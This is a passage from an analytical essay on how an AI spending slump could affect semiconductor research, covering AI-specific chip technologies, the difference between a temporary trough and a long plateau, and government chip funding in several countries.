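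Thompson and Spanuth also calculated that if past trends continued, the industry would have room for only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as a sign that the trends couldn't last rather than as a forecast. The market has since grown much faster than they assumed, from $343 billion in 2016 to $1,555 billion in Gartner's forecast for 2026. This growth of 16% a year exceeds the 13% growth in fixed costs.

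Without AI, their worry would look much more reasonable. Deloitte's estimates for 2026, which leave out most of the jump in memory prices, imply about $475 billion in sales of chips other than AI chips. That is growth of only about 3% a year from the whole market in 2016. This slightly understates growth without AI, because some AI chips have replaced ordinary server chips that would otherwise have sold. Still, it suggests that AI only interrupted the backward cycle, and that a long slump could restart it.

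A backward cycle makes a slowdown larger, but it doesn't have to bring progress to a halt. As an invented example, suppose a slump slows progress by 10%. Suppose too that every 10% slowdown reduces chip sales by 4%, and that research and progress then fall by the same 4%. The second slowdown causes a third of 1.6%, and so on, for a total of

10% ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17%

Progress would spiral towards zero only if each slowdown caused another at least as large. If λ were 0.5, the total would be 12.5%.

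### Technology with few other buyers

Accelerators use the same transistor technology as phones and PCs, but they also rely on technology that other products use much less. The four main examples differ in how well they could survive without AI customers.

- **Low-precision arithmetic units** would be the easiest to keep. They need no special factory or material, and phone and PC chips already contain similar circuits for their own AI features. Since number formats can't shrink much further, less research on them would also cost buyers little.
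- **Advanced packaging** has some other customers, because AMD and Intel build server processors from several dies. They would support research on joining chips together, but AI buys nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and server processors don't need large numbers of memory stacks beside them.
- **Rack-scale links**, such as the ones that join Nvidia's 72 GPUs, have few obvious buyers. Even supercomputers mostly use standard networks. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022), in *Reinventing High Performance Computing*, found that 420 of the 500 fastest used either gigabit Ethernet or InfiniBand.
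- **HBM** is probably the most exposed, because it needs its own research and production lines as well as its own customers.

Supercomputers use HBM, but governments buy too few of them to replace AI demand. The three largest American machines planned when Reed and colleagues wrote cost about $600 million each. Their combined cost equals about a day and a half of Nvidia's current data-centre revenue.

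The history of supercomputers also shows that specialised technology with a small market can lose to mass-market products. Companies such as Thinking Machines and Kendall Square Research designed their own hardware, then failed or left the business after one or two generations. Cheap PC processors, which improved quickly because millions of people bought them, replaced this hardware. By 2021, 96% of the 500 fastest supercomputers used Intel or AMD processors.

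Supercomputers kept getting faster because their builders could switch to mass-market parts, such as the PC processors that were improving very fast in the 1990s. In an AI slump, accelerator designers could similarly fall back on the ordinary memory used in graphics cards and phones. That switch would be less attractive, because ordinary memory is much slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and isn't improving as fast as PC processors were.

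### A trough or a plateau

In each of the three downturns, chip sales were growing again within about two years, although equipment makers took much longer to recover from the first. Companies could therefore protect research by spending savings, finishing nodes they had nearly completed and waiting for customers to return. These measures would not protect research through a slump that lasted a decade. Even TSMC's savings would last only a few years in a deep slump if it cut nothing. After about five years, it would also have finished most of the nodes it began in the boom, and would have to decide whether to start new ones for a market that hadn't grown.

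In the research model, a ten-year plateau also costs more than twice as much progress as a 30% cut that lasts three years.

Chipmakers would keep their current sales if AI companies held annual spending steady, but would lose most of those sales if AI companies stopped adding computing capacity. If AI companies replace accelerators after five years and have been buying 50% more each year, orders would fall by 80% in the first year without expansion, because the companies would only need to replace the chips they bought five years earlier. Orders would then take another four years to return to their peak. Spending would fall further than orders, because newer chips do the same work for less money. Much the same happened to telecommunications suppliers after 2001.

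The PC market in the 2010s is a better example of a plateau than any of the three downturns. PC sales grew by about 9% a year from 2000 to 2010, and then people began keeping their machines longer. Intel's progress slowed, but TSMC kept advancing the leading edge because phone makers were paying it to. AI later became the next source of growth. If AI spending levels off, no source of growth of similar size is obviously ready to replace it.

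A long plateau would help researchers by freeing some machines at foundries. Gottscho, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Innovating at Speed and at Scale*, complain that foundries keep their factories full to stay profitable, which leaves no room for experiments on new technology. Foundries would still worry about unfamiliar materials contaminating their production lines, and somebody would have to pay for the experiments.

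### What governments could replace

Government money doesn't depend directly on AI revenue, so it could keep some research going through a slump. But most of the large programmes were designed to build factories in particular countries.

The US Department of Commerce oversees $50 billion in chip programmes, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion of this for factories and equipment, according to an earlier GAO report, leaving about $11 billion, mainly for research. The factory money is further along. By January 2025 the department had awarded $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, to 40 factory projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

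The research programme has been much less steady. The Commerce Department has since cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards, according to Legis1, and cut ties with Natcast, the non-profit that was to run a national chip research centre. Officials told the American Institute of Physics that they would still spend all the money, mainly through an open call for proposals.

So far, the new awards have gone to a wide range of technologies:

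- In July 2026 the department signed letters of intent for up to $874 million, for work on photonics, packaging, AI memory and materials, according to Jamison (2026), in *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*.
- In October it announced up to $389 million for energy semiconductors, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026).
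- In November it completed an award of up to $100 million to a quantum computing company, described in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026).

The July funding is the most relevant to accelerators, and it equals just over 1% of what American chip companies spent on research in 2024. None of these awards is aimed mainly at smaller transistors, which fits an older pattern. Gottscho and colleagues found that American public funding had mostly gone to experimental devices, and that research on advanced transistors was "virtually non-existent" in the country.

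South Korea and Europe also spend more on production than on research. In April 2025 South Korea raised its support package to 33 trillion won (about $23 billion), including about 20 trillion won in cheap loans. The European Chips Act of 2023 was meant to attract €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030, with about €3.3 billion from the EU's own budget for research, design and pilot production lines.

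China set up its third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The fund buys stakes in companies and doesn't publish a separate research budget. Hutcheson notes that China also subsidises chip research, but considers this mostly irrelevant to the leading edge because North American customers buy more than 90% of advanced wafers. That may be too dismissive, because Chinese factories buy a lot of foreign equipment, as they did in 2023, which helps equipment makers pay for research that benefits everyone.

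Japan has made the largest direct bet on a new node. By April 2026 its government had approved 2.354 trillion yen (about $15 billion) of research aid for Rapidus (Arab News, *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus*, 2026). It had also put in 250 billion yen of equity by June and plans to raise that to 650 billion (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026). Banks plan to lend about 2 trillion yen more, with the state guaranteeing around 80% (Adnkronos, *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*).

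About 90% of the aid and equity provided to Rapidus by the summer was officially for research. But the 631.5 billion yen approved in April was mainly for refining prototypes, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). The equity helps pay for production equipment as well as research on a 1.4-nanometre node, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026). Rapidus plans to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in fiscal 2027, about two years after TSMC, so the money is mostly helping it catch up rather than extending the frontier.

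These sums are small compared with the research spending a severe slump could remove. A 10% cut to the roughly $99 billion that chip companies spent on research in 2023 would remove about $10 billion a year. Japan's April award and the American letters of intent from July would total less than half of that, even if repeated every year.

Rapidus could also lose its best chance of finding customers. It still needs to secure them before production starts, according to a Reuters report in 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026). One analyst quoted there expects Rapidus to win business from companies that can't get enough capacity at TSMC. In an AI slump, TSMC would have capacity to spare, so those companies would have much less reason to risk an unproven foundry. Japan could keep Rapidus alive with more public money, but its factory might have few orders.
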